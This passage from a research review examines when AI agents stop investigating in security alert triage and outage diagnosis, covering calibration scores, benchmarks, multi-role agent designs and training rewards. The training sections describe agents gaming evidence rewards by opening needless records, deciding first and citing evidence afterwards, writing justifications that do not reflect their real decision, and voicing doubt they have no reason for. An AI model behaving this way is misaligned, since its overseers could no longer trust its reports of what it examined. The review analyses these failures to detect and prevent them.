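- Brier score = average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²
- expected calibration error = Σ (share of alerts in group g) × |average stated probability in g − actual attack rate in g|

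Each group in the second formula contains alerts with similar stated probabilities. Lower values are better for both formulas. An agent that gives every alert in the example a 5% chance of being an attack has a calibration error of zero, although it can't tell one alert from another. Its Brier score is 0.0475, while an agent that made up to three searches and updated its probability by Bayes' rule would have a Brier score of about 0.040.

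*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* recommends reporting such measures alongside accuracy. It also distinguishes two failures that often look alike in a final verdict. "Semantic miscalibration" is a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. "Metacognitive miscalibration" occurs when a model misjudges its own competence and so makes poor choices about whether to answer, search or ask for help.

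Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of attack and the escalation threshold is just under 2%. An agent that states 0.5% and dismisses the alert is acting consistently with its estimate, but the estimate is wrong, so it needs better probabilities. If another agent correctly states 5% and still dismisses the alert, it needs a better rule for acting on probabilities. A tester can distinguish these errors by asking for a probability with each verdict and checking whether the verdict matches the action that probability implies.

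The same method is harder to apply to each decision to search or stop, because the agent would have to predict how much another query would reduce the loss, and the tester would need to know the actual reduction. The framework's proponents acknowledge that defining calibration across a sequence of decisions still needs research.

### Evidence or turn count

An agent that stops after nine searches may have found enough evidence, may be running out of turns, or may tend to stop around that point regardless of what it has found. Changing one condition at a time distinguishes these possibilities. The table shows when three invented agents would stop.

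| What makes the agent stop | Decisive record at search 3, limit of 10 | Record at search 8, limit of 10 | Record at search 3, limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| The approaching limit | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| A habitual number of searches | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The middle column doesn't distinguish the agent that stops on evidence from the one that stops near its limit. The habitual agent makes both errors. It stops before the record appears in one case and keeps searching after finding it in the others.

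Existing transcripts provide weaker evidence. Bi and colleagues plotted the step at which each agent first queried the true cause against the total number of actions it took. If agents stop because of the evidence they find, runs that reach the cause later should also end later. But a difficult incident can delay both, so the tester still needs to move the record within the same incident.

Lu and colleagues checked whether each query followed up relevant services from the previous result. The agent did so at least partly in 54.3% of rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24.9% with Qwen3.5-Plus. An agent with a low rate may stop at a sensible time by accident, because its results have little influence on what it does next.

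### How far an investigation gets

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) presents ACED-Bench, a benchmark that records how far an agent gets before it stops. Its repair tasks simulate systems such as greenhouses and data centers whose output has dropped. The agent has 15 experiments to find which of about 25 controls will restore the output. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowing how greenhouses work doesn't reveal the answer. A fix passes if it recovers at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix the researchers' search found. Full acceptance also requires a mostly correct account of the cause.

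GPT-6 Astra gained full acceptance in 43% of 54 test systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. The models failed at different stages. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a control that acts on the cause, without changing anything else, in only 59% of its runs. The two GPT-6 models did this in over 90% of theirs, but tried a combination and dose that worked in only about half. Agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation, so an agent can repair a system and still have the wrong diagnosis.

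Some unfinished investigations were not premature closures. Doubling the experiment limit raised Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate by 13 percentage points, so the original limit had probably ended some of its runs too soon. Agents saw only the latest result and their own notes at each turn. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, which suggests that it had been losing track of earlier evidence.

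No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. The agents rarely recommended a fix for both causes, which is consistent with search satisficing. The difficulty of combining two controls doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-6 Astra repaired 61% of the systems in which two controls work mainly together. In those systems, adjusting one control achieves little, so the agent has an obvious reason to continue. When there are two independent causes, the first fix brings a real improvement and may look like the answer. However, scripted procedures with the same number of experiments couldn't solve these cases either, so the cases may need more experiments.

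The repair tasks can't detect stalling, because using all 15 experiments doesn't lower the score. A companion set of causal questions can measure it better. The researchers marked the turn at which an agent first had strong evidence for the right answer and counted the turns it took afterwards. In a third of the failed runs without a turn limit, the agent had found such evidence but still ended with a wrong answer. A test that checked only whether the agent had gathered enough evidence would have passed those runs.

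### What can make a test misleading

Many of these measures require reading the transcripts, a job researchers often give to a language model. Tran and colleagues avoided using models as judges because such models tend to favor their own answers, may lack specialist knowledge and can give different scores on different runs. Judges also disagree about where a run went wrong. For *ReCast* (2026), three models tried to identify the decisive mistake in each of 1,496 failed agent runs. All three agreed on 766 (51%), and 384 needed manual review.

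Human review can overstate the accuracy of model-written labels when reviewers see the labels first, because accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one independently. In the study by Lu and colleagues, reviewers saw the model's label for the purpose of each query and accepted 96% of the sample. A better check is to have people label a sample without seeing the model's choices. Chen and colleagues did this for their measure of strong evidence, and the human and the model agreed on 85% of turns.

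Knowing the answer can also bias a judge, as it did the doctors who reviewed cases with known outcomes. Gopal and Krishnan gave a model the true cause of each outage and had it look for a chain of evidence the agent could have followed. They classed the failure as a reasoning error if the model found such a chain, and the data as ambiguous if it didn't. They acknowledge that a model with the answer can construct a chain that the evidence alone would not have favored over others. Some of the supposed reasoning errors may therefore have been cases that no agent could have solved.

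An agent's written reasoning may not reflect the basis of its decision. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes an automatic check that rejects an answer if it contradicts the reasoning before it. This would catch an agent that lists strong signs of theft and then writes "benign", but it would miss one that decides on "backup" from the alert's title alone and then writes a consistent justification. Opening a record doesn't prove that the agent used it either. The tester can instead change the record the agent cites so that it supports the opposite verdict, then run the case again. If the verdict stays the same, the record probably wasn't the reason for it.

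Benchmark incidents can also be much simpler than real ones. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, found that simple rules matched or beat leading root-cause methods on four public benchmarks. An agent may be right to stop early on such incidents, because the most prominent signal is usually the cause. Testers should therefore compare their agents with a simple rule. In ACED-Bench, a script that ranked controls by their correlation with output and then tested them found nearly as many working fixes as the best model.

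Real incidents are also hard to score because nobody knows the full answer. CloudIR-Bench takes its causes from what companies chose to publish, which may leave out a contributing fault. An agent that found the omitted fault would lose marks for being more thorough than the reference. Staged incidents avoid this problem, but their mix of faults is artificial, so an agent's error rate on them may not match its rate on real incidents.

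## Agent designs that keep rival explanations open

The simplest way to change how an agent investigates is to change its instructions. Kim and colleagues tried two new prompts on 70 of OpenRCA's bank incidents, using Claude Sonnet 4, the least accurate of their five models. In one prompt, they required the agent to state a hypothesis for every category of measurement, such as memory or network traffic. In the other, they described common mistakes, including accepting the first anomaly as the cause, and told the agent to avoid them.

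Neither prompt meaningfully improved the diagnoses. The first led the agent to consider categories it had ignored, such as memory use, but it misread the data about as often as before. With the second, the agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes. General teaching about bias similarly did little for medical students.

Kim and colleagues conclude that better prompts can't fix the misreading, but results from one weak model are limited evidence for that. With the original prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 fully solved only 4.4% of the bank incidents, or about three in 70, so even doubling its success rate would have been hard to tell from chance.

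Requiring a fixed number of explanations has a different drawback. Riddell and colleagues required three per incident and noticed that models often "reach" for a second and third when they have only one good idea. On the easier of the two systems, the best model's first hypothesis was right in 31% of cases, and at least one of its three was right in 36%. Two random guesses would have added almost as much. On the harder system, the second and third hypotheses raised the figure from 3.5% to 8.8%, far more than guessing would have.

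Filler explanations can also mislead readers. An agent that lists "stolen password" third without having searched for any sign of it appears to have considered theft. A better instruction might let the agent keep the list as short as the evidence allows, and ask it to name the finding that would distinguish each alternative from the leading explanation.

### Why agents review their own verdicts badly

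Two of the five strategies in ALERT-BENCH, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, had the agent review its own verdict before submitting it. Tsegai and colleagues counted the changes these reviews made. The last row is an estimate based on the roughly 90% of verdicts that were correct before the review.

| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed | 95 | 157 |
| Wrong verdicts repaired | 16 | 25 |
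| Correct verdicts broken | 79 | 132 |
| Repairs expected from reversing as many verdicts at random | 9 | 15 |

The reviews were only slightly better than random at identifying wrong verdicts. Self-Refine mostly shifted verdicts toward escalation, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification changed 79 escalations to dismissals, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

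A review in the same context usually adds no evidence. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving a new record. In terms of Bayes' rule, rereading a finding has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave the odds unchanged unless the first reading contained a mistake that the model can recognize the second time, such as an arithmetic error. The agent at the insurance company had made no such mistake, and rereading its notes about the backup account would not have shown it that the destination address was new.

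### Comparing explanations in a matrix

Intelligence agencies compare rival explanations using the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method developed by Richards Heuer for US intelligence. The analyst lists every explanation as a column and every finding as a row, then works across each row, scoring how well the finding fits each explanation from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative scores count, because the leading explanation is the one with the least evidence against it.

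For the transfer at the insurance company, the matrix might look like this.

| Finding | Scheduled backup | Theft with a stolen password | Move to a new storage provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup account made the transfer | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The transfer was very large | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It happened at 02:10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| That night's backup had finished at 01:35 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| The address was new | −2 | 2 | 2 |
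| **Sum of negative scores** | **−4** | **0** | **0** |

The original agent had only the first three findings, and none of them counts against theft. In the completed matrix, theft and a new provider are tied, so the agent should next look for something that separates them, such as a contract with the new provider.

The scoring has serious flaws, though. An explanation that strongly fits four findings and clashes with a fifth can rank below one that barely fits anything but clashes less. Scoring each row separately makes it easy to count the same evidence twice, for example when two searches share a blind spot. The matrix also leaves out how common each explanation is. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, point out that ACH therefore departs from Bayes' rule when some explanations start out much more likely than others. This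 is nearly always the case in alert triage, where only one alert in a thousand may be an attack.

Their data came from an experiment in which 50 intelligence analysts worked on the same problem, half of them using ACH. The analysts estimated which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to, giving a probability for each. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of these the man had.

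ACH did not make the estimates more accurate. The average error in each probability was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.77 with ACH and 1.54 without. Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which characteristics were informative (a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17), but this didn't improve their final estimates. They were also less likely to use the tribes' population shares.

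Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 1 helped more, reducing the average error by 35%. An agent's software could do this automatically, although it would help only if the list included the true explanation.

The experiment may not be a fair test of ACH, whose supporters recommend it for large amounts of messy evidence. Earlier tests used numerical evidence that participants could assume was perfectly accurate, as Karvetski and Mandel (2023) note in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, but real logs can be incomplete or forged.

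Language models can fill in such a matrix quickly, but there is little evidence on whether doing so improves their diagnoses. In *GroundWork* (2026), a model scored evidence against two opposing five-year forecasts about dependence on Chinese magnets. Much of the evidence described problems that both forecasts took for granted, so it didn't favor either. It is useful to know this before choosing a forecast, but the example was an illustration and did not measure accuracy.

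*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 15 models proposed hypotheses for 988 cases, including 146 computer outages. The researchers built each case by removing the conclusions from a finished expert document, such as an investigation report. The models worked either directly or with a choice of 12 structured techniques, including ACH. Another model then compared and rated the resulting sets of hypotheses. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points, but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models, by nearly 60, the largest drop. For comparison, about 360 points separated the best model from the worst. One observed problem was "candidate compression", which suggests that possible explanations dropped out as the model passed its work from one technique to the next. The ratings measured the quality of the hypotheses,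 not whether they were true, and the test did not isolate the effect of ACH.

### Separate roles in AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA in response to the failures they found in ALERT-BENCH. AIDA divides triage among three language-model roles and an ordinary program. All four share a ledger, a record of the case where entries can be added but never changed.

1. **Investigation.** The Strategist decides what to look up. The program, called the Executor, runs each search and records the result, distinguishing a search that found nothing from one that failed. A round allows up to five searches.
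2. **Proposed verdict.** The Strategist commits to a verdict, cites the ledger entries that support it and states its confidence.
3. **Challenge.** The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can cite evidence that contradicts the verdict or name missing evidence that could change it. It cannot search.
4. **Judgment.** The Judge gives the final verdict or sends the case back with a question, for up to three rounds.

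The Judge requires stronger proof to dismiss an alert. It needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. A lack of related attack activity isn't sufficient by itself.

In one case, the Strategist proposed escalating an alert, with a confidence of 0.95, because a user had logged in to an email account seven times in three minutes. The Adversary replied that every login had succeeded and come from the same internal address, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert as benign.

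Using GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), compared with 91 for the best of the five earlier strategies. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample and AIDA escalated 18.4% of it, so only about 12 escalations were needless. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the earlier strategies did not consistently search more before dismissing. It cost about 11 cents per alert, or $2,600 a day for a center with 24,000 daily alerts.

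To find out which roles mattered, Tsegai and colleagues removed some and reran the test on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack. F1, scored from 0 to 1, combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that were correct. The error counts were calculated from the published rates.

| Design | Attacks missed | Needless escalations | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
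| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The full design missed the same number of attacks as the Strategist alone. It made four fewer needless escalations but used more than five times as many tokens. Letting the Adversary make the final decision lowered the score, and this was the only significant difference from the full design. The test was too small to show whether the challenge helps.

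The results on all 1,247 alerts support the same conclusion. The Judge correctly overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of them needless escalations. It never overturned a proposal to dismiss a real attack, and it never asked for another round of searching. The fall in missed attacks from 40% to 3% must therefore have come from the Strategist's investigation, before the Judge challenged any verdict.

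The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of this improvement. Besides the warning about empty results, they included a statement that dismissal was the higher-stakes decision and a direction to try different searches when the first ones found little. These instructions are more specific than Kim's warnings because they state what to do after a particular result. But Tsegai and colleagues refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same attack, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. With the same prompts, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second attack scenario from the same family of datasets, but the researchers did not run simpler agents there for comparison.

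The challenge might still help with wrong dismissals. The Strategist made only seven in the main test, so the Adversary had few chances to catch one. The Adversary could also judge only the evidence that the Strategist had collected. In the second scenario, the system missed one attack alert. All three roles agreed to dismiss it because the Strategist's search had returned only the original alert. An Adversary with its own searches would have had a better chance of finding the rest of the attack. Testers could measure this by giving it a mix of correct dismissals and ones they know to be wrong.

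Whether extra rounds of investigation help also depends on the model. With them, GPT-OSS 120B corrected seven proposals without making any correct ones wrong, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 but made 33 correct ones wrong.

### Specialists who start from different places

In AIDA, one investigator gathers all the evidence, so its first idea can shape the rest of the investigation. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) instead uses several investigators to diagnose software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The person who reports a failure often suggests a cause, and in early experiments a single agent tended to adopt it.

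Their system first rewrites the report to include only the symptoms. Software then condenses the truck's recording, which can be several gigabytes, into a timeline. Up to five specialists work in separate sessions. One builds a fault tree, another uses looser methods to look for overlooked causes, a third traces the program code, and a fourth checks recent code changes. Only the fifth sees the reporter's theory, and it must look for evidence for and against it. Every hypothesis must include evidence against it or a statement that the specialist found none. The system merges matching hypotheses and ranks them, partly by how many specialists proposed them.

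The system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 of 12 past incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent running on the same model. The system's median cost was $8.69 per incident, and the single agent's was $0.94. A difference of two cases could easily be chance. The comparison also didn't give the single agent the same budget, which would have paid for about eight more attempts. Two engineers who knew the correct fixes disagreed about the explanations, with one accepting a top-three hypothesis in nine cases and the other in only four.

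Individual cases show the effect of the separation more clearly. In one, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp after briefly exceeding its speed limit, and the reporter blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed this theory. A specialist that hadn't seen the theory found that the higher speed had switched off the truck's search for dangerous terrain. In another case, only the specialist assigned to the reporter's theory produced the right explanation, so hiding the theory from all the specialists would have meant missing it.

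In the first of these cases, the correct answer was the terrain problem, but it ranked third because only one specialist had found it. A security agent that ranks explanations by agreement could rank a theft below a backup in the same way, because most investigators will think of a backup first.

### Leaving the evidence to ordinary code

Dividing an investigation also creates handoffs where evidence can get lost. When Kim and colleagues let the two parts of OpenRCA's agent share code and full results as well as short summaries, communication failures fell by up to 15 percentage points.

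*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) went further and used ordinary code instead of the language model to search for anomalies. The code compares each measurement with its normal range for the day and checks logs and request traces for signs of trouble. It then produces a set of evidence cards, each listing a component, the type of problem, when it began and the possible reasons for it. The model reads these cards and can request more detail, but it never handles the raw telemetry.

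In one telecom failure, the code produced six cards. The model ruled out two databases because their activity had spiked around 04:02, while service to customers didn't deteriorate until 04:19. It then had to choose between a slow program and the machine hosting it. A faulty machine should have slowed both programs running on it, but the other program was healthy, so the model correctly identified the slow program as the source of the fault. Having few candidates and the relevant facts in view let it focus on the differences between them.

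EviRCA solved 40.6% and 43.9% of the OpenRCA incidents with two models, using 15 to 26 times fewer tokens than OpenRCA's own agent, which solved about 13% with the same models. But the general agents that Huang and colleagues tested scored 20–46% on part of the same benchmark, so a flexible agent with a strong model may do equally well. EviRCA also received the number of faults in each incident, so it never had to decide whether to look for another.

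The design can still close a case too early, because the model can't consider a cause for which the code produced no card. In the online market's data, the true component was missing from the cards in 89.6% of the network faults that EviRCA failed to diagnose. Across all failures with a single fault, it was missing in only 22.5%. In another 35%, the model chose a component further along the chain of failures because its symptoms were stronger.

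### Whether agreement counts as evidence

Several of these designs treat agreement between agents as evidence for their conclusion, which is sound only if the agents could have made different mistakes. Suppose an agent dismisses 95% of benign alerts and 40% of attacks, and the prior odds of an attack are 0.0526, as in the earlier example. If three agents dismiss an alert and their errors are independent, the odds fall to 0.004, well below the escalation threshold of 0.02. If the agents always make the same errors, the second and third dismissals add no evidence, so the odds fall only to 0.022 and the alert should still go to an analyst.

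Real agents are somewhere in between. All five strategies in ALERT-BENCH ran on the same model, and all five missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, with the same miss rates, they would have had only about nine missed alerts in common. Changing the model doesn't necessarily help either. Figures from Wang and colleagues imply that Qwen3.7-Plus failed on 94% of the incidents where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, but only 15% of those where it succeeded.

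The models account for only part of this overlap. Some incidents are harder for any investigator, and both models read the same evidence cards, so a missing card would mislead both. For someone deciding whether to trust the models' agreement, the size of the overlap matters more than the reason for it. Testers can measure that size on incidents with known causes.

The specialists in the Volvo system used different methods but shared a model and a timeline. Eight of the nine hypotheses that an engineer accepted came from at least two specialists. This is weak evidence for ranking hypotheses by agreement, because Seegers and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected hypotheses also came from more than one specialist.

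Disagreement between agents may be more useful than agreement in triage. If a security center had run all five ALERT-BENCH strategies and dismissed an alert only when all five agreed, it would have missed 12% of the attack alerts and escalated 27% of all alerts. The majority vote among three runs of one strategy missed 54% of the attack alerts. Running five strategies on every alert takes a lot of compute, and AIDA did better on both measures, but the comparison shows how many attacks a majority vote can dismiss. A second agent is also more useful if it starts with different evidence. At the insurance company, another agent that looked up the backup account would probably have repeated the first one's mistake, but one that started from the destination address would have seen that the address was new.

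## Training agents to know when they have enough evidence

Training can change the underlying model, which instructions and agent designs leave unchanged. But ordinary training may be one reason agents stop early. Many training tasks, like exam questions, supply every fact the answer requires, and a model trained only on such tasks never has to detect missing information.

The reward can add to the problem. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training program makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely in future. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess after one search receives as much reward as the same answer after a careful investigation. If escalations and wrong answers both receive zero reward, guessing instead of escalating can only increase the model's reward.

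### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose an outage has two possible causes, and one of them has a probability of 0.70 given the evidence so far. The agent can name a cause, escalate the case or make one more query. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −k, and an escalation scores 0. The query subtracts 0.15 from the score. It has a 60% chance of raising the leading cause's probability to 0.95 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.325, which would put the other cause ahead at 0.675.

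An answer with probability p of being right is worth p − k(1 − p) on average. If there is no penalty for wrong answers (k = 0), answering now is worth 0.70, while querying first is worth 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.675 − 0.15 = 0.69. The agent therefore does best to answer immediately, although it will be wrong 30% of the time.

If k = 4, answering now is worth 0.70 − 4 × 0.30 = −0.50, so an agent that stops now should escalate, which is worth 0. If it queries and the leading cause rises to 0.95, answering is worth 0.75. If the other cause comes out ahead at 0.675, answering is worth −0.625, so the agent should escalate. Querying is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.15 = 0.30, which makes it the best choice.

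| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answer now | Escalate now | Query first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.70** | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | **0.61** |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0 | **0.30** |
| 15 | −3.80 | **0** | −0.03 |

In this example, any penalty above about 0.07 makes querying better than answering. Above 14, the agent does best to escalate without querying. A very large penalty can therefore also end an investigation too early, because the agent sends the case to an analyst before making a useful search.

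### Paired conversations in CaRT

A more direct method is to train a model on the decision to stop. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) did this in *CaRT* with pairs of nearly identical conversations, one where the model should stop and one where it should continue. They made the medical pairs in five steps.

1. Language models played a doctor questioning a patient. After each of the patient's answers, another model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempted a diagnosis 50 times. The share of correct attempts measured how much the conversation had revealed so far.
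2. The researchers looked for a single question and answer that raised this share by at least 50 percentage points.
3. They removed that exchange and had GPT-4o ask a different question instead, repeating this until they found a version in which fewer than 30% of the attempts were correct.
4. They labeled the original conversation "stop" and the altered one "continue", and GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each decision.
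5. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write the explanation and then give either a final diagnosis or the words "Need More Information".

Both conversations in a pair have the same number of questions and differ only in the last one, so the model can't tell them apart by length. At the insurance company, one transcript might end with the decisive search of the account's past addresses and the other with a search of the backup software's release notes.

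In the medical test, a separate model asked the questions, the trained model decided when to stop, and Llama made the diagnosis from the conversation up to that point. CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than stopping after a fixed number of questions, when both asked the same number on average. It also did better than the untrained model and a model trained on the same number of examples from random points in conversations. In three conversations plotted in the paper, the untrained model rarely stopped, while the model trained on random points became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. With CaRT's paired training, the probability of stopping jumped when the decisive answer arrived.

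CaRT's lead was smaller on skin diseases, which were not part of its training, but the two comparison models did worse there than asking a fixed number of questions. In mathematics, the model decided when to stop reasoning rather than when to stop asking questions. Liu and colleagues took the point in a solution where stopping worked better than continuing and paired it with an earlier point in the same solution. On a 2025 competition exam, CaRT solved more problems than the untrained and conventionally trained models and wrote less. This result matters less for triage because a model gets no new facts by thinking longer about a mathematics problem.

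The pairs accounted for most of the medical improvement, and the value of the explanations is less clear. On 102 conversations from new pairs, a model trained without explanations made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 66% for full CaRT and 57% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues argue that the explanations still helped, because a simple classifier applied to the models' internal states did better with full CaRT (77% versus 65%). But they tested that classifier on only about 30 conversations, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

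A triage agent would also need to learn when to escalate a case, which CaRT doesn't teach. The model could only stop or continue, and the researchers removed test conversations in which Llama's success rate never reached 10%, which are the cases an agent should escalate. A version for triage would need a third kind of example, in which the decisive record doesn't exist and the right decision is to escalate.

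### When trained search agents answer

Reinforcement learning has made some search agents less likely to answer without evidence. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the SeekBench benchmark, which counts evidence as good if a search result is clear and contains enough information to answer the query. Three experts labeled 190 transcripts to develop the method, and GPT-4.1-mini then labeled 28,493 more from seven sets of factual questions. All the agents were versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

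| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but never answered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Untrained model with examples in its prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Four agents trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Search-R1, one of the four | 22.6% | 18.7% |

Training nearly halved the rate of unsupported answers but almost tripled the rate of missed answers. Search-R1 had the lowest rate of unsupported answers and by far the highest rate of missed answers.

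In an appendix, Shao and colleagues state that in 76.5% of trajectories, the trained agents answered overconfidently before they had sufficient evidence. This can't measure the same thing as the 35.3% in the table, which is safer to cite because it has an explicit definition. By either figure, early answers remained common after training, and they were usually wrong. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without any.

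Training did not make the agents' reasoning better supported. The untrained model with examples in its prompt did best on this measure, but only 27% of its reasoning steps matched the retrieved evidence. One trained agent, asked to name the winner of a television show, retrieved a page with the answer but ignored it and searched further before giving the right name.

Search-R1 also shows why a lower rate of early answers doesn't prove that an agent responds to evidence. Its training rewarded only the final outcome. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* describes a test in which all of Search-R1's searches failed. The agent answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions, and searched until it ran out of turns on 45%. At any given step, it was no more likely to stop after a longer run of failures.

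Stating a penalty for searching in the prompt was a poor substitute for training. When the same researchers told three small untrained models that each search carried a penalty of 0.05 and a correct answer a reward of 1, the models still waited until their last permitted action to answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, responded partly to the evidence.

### Rewarding evidence as well as the answer

Kwok and colleagues trained a model on DataTrace, their test of fault-finding in databases, with a reward that includes the evidence the agent examined:

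reward = correct × (w₁ + w₂ × evidence recall) − w₃ × decoy

Here "correct" is 1 for the right cause and 0 otherwise, "decoy" is 1 if the agent blames a planted false lead, and the trainer chooses the three weights. Suppose the first two weights are both 1. In the earlier example of the wrong revenue figure, the agent that inspected the exchange rates and the payments would earn 2. The agent that blamed the same table after reading a third of the relevant evidence would earn 1.33. If the reward depended only on the answer, both agents would earn the same amount.

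The model attempted each task 12 times, and the training program compared each attempt's reward with the average for those 12. Kwok and colleagues also tried two methods that use a fixed set of examples. In imitation, the model learned to copy well-supported investigations. In preference training, it learned to prefer a well-supported investigation to an unsupported one that reached the same answer. The two tests below used different sets of cases, so only figures from the same test are comparable. The last column is calculated from the other two.

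| Training | Correct cause | Unsupported share of correct answers | Correct and supported, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Test 1:* none | 22.8% | 9.8% | 20.6% |
| *Test 1:* imitation | 34.1% | 39.3% | 20.7% |
| *Test 1:* imitation, then preference training | 27.5% | 42.9% | 15.7% |
| *Test 2:* none | 29.2% | 16.3% | 24.4% |
| *Test 2:* reinforcement learning with the evidence reward | 36.7% | 5.4% | 34.7% |

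Training the model to imitate examples produced more correct answers but hardly any more that were supported by evidence, even though every example was well supported. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the short examples taught the model to answer decisively. Reinforcement learning made its answers both more accurate and better supported.

In a further test on faults caused by a renamed column, most of the improvement came without the evidence reward. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers cut the unsupported share from 62.2% to 29.2%, and adding the evidence reward reduced it to 20.8%. This is evidence against blaming final-answer rewards for every shortcut. An agent that investigates properly may be right more often, in which case rewarding correct answers also encourages proper investigation.

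This kind of training also requires the model to investigate properly some of the time. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, almost always used a shortcut to identify renamed columns. None of its attempts reached the same answer by a better-supported route, so training had nothing better to reinforce, and the unsupported share barely changed (27.6% before training and 26.3% after).

The benefit carried over to two simulated data systems that the model had not trained on. For renamed columns, the unsupported share fell from 71.9% to 37.5% in one system and from 76.5% to 60.8% in the other. Kwok and colleagues also gave a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, a related form of training, but its gains on their main benchmark were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6%, and the unsupported share stayed at about 13%.

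### Padded searches and late evidence

A reward for evidence recall encourages an agent to open more records, whether or not it needs them. DataTrace's training reward doesn't penalize opening irrelevant records, so an agent that opened everything would get the full evidence bonus. The limit of 16 steps per attempt restricted how much an agent could open but didn't remove the incentive. Kwok and colleagues selected training material using a different score, which also counts evidence precision and subtracts a penalty for the resources the investigation used. That score would be a better reward for a triage agent, which may have thousands of logs to open.

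CaRT had a related problem when Liu and colleagues followed its paired training with reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct decision to stop or continue but did not penalize additional questions. The medical conversations became longer, and the mathematical reasoning became slightly longer with no gain in performance.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that 77–94% of search episodes added no new evidence. Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, mostly because the agents continued for longer after they had stopped finding anything new. Rewarding agents for the number of searches would therefore reinforce a habit that often accompanies failure. A penalty per query discourages unnecessary searches, but it has to stay below the value of the information. In the two-cause example with k = 4, the agent should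 stop querying once the penalty exceeds 0.45.

An agent could also decide first and collect evidence afterwards. DataTrace's reward depends on which records the agent opened, not on when it opened them or whether they affected its answer. Kwok and colleagues checked for this in a small pilot with an untrained model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the agent opened a relevant record, they replaced the contents with a notice that access was restricted. Of 17 diagnoses that had originally been correct and supported, only two changed. The agent may have found the same facts elsewhere, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent used a record just because it opened it.

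*FORT-Searcher* (2026), which presents training tasks designed to resist shortcuts, checks whether a model names the correct answer before that answer first appears in the search results. This works for questions with many possible answers, but a triage agent chooses between two verdicts set from the start, "malicious" and "benign". A trainer could instead ask the agent for the probability of an attack after every search. The trainer could also give the evidence bonus only if the verdict changes when the decisive record is reversed, as in the paired test cases. Padding and late citations would then earn much less reward, though each training case would need a second run.

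### Invented doubt and excessive escalation

If a reward favors cautious language, a model can learn to express doubt it has no reason for. One safeguard is to reward the accuracy of its stated probability, for example with 1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score. The model then earns the most on average by stating the probability that the evidence supports. If the leading cause has a probability of 0.70, stating 0.70 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 0.50 earns 0.75 and stating 0.99 earns about 0.71.

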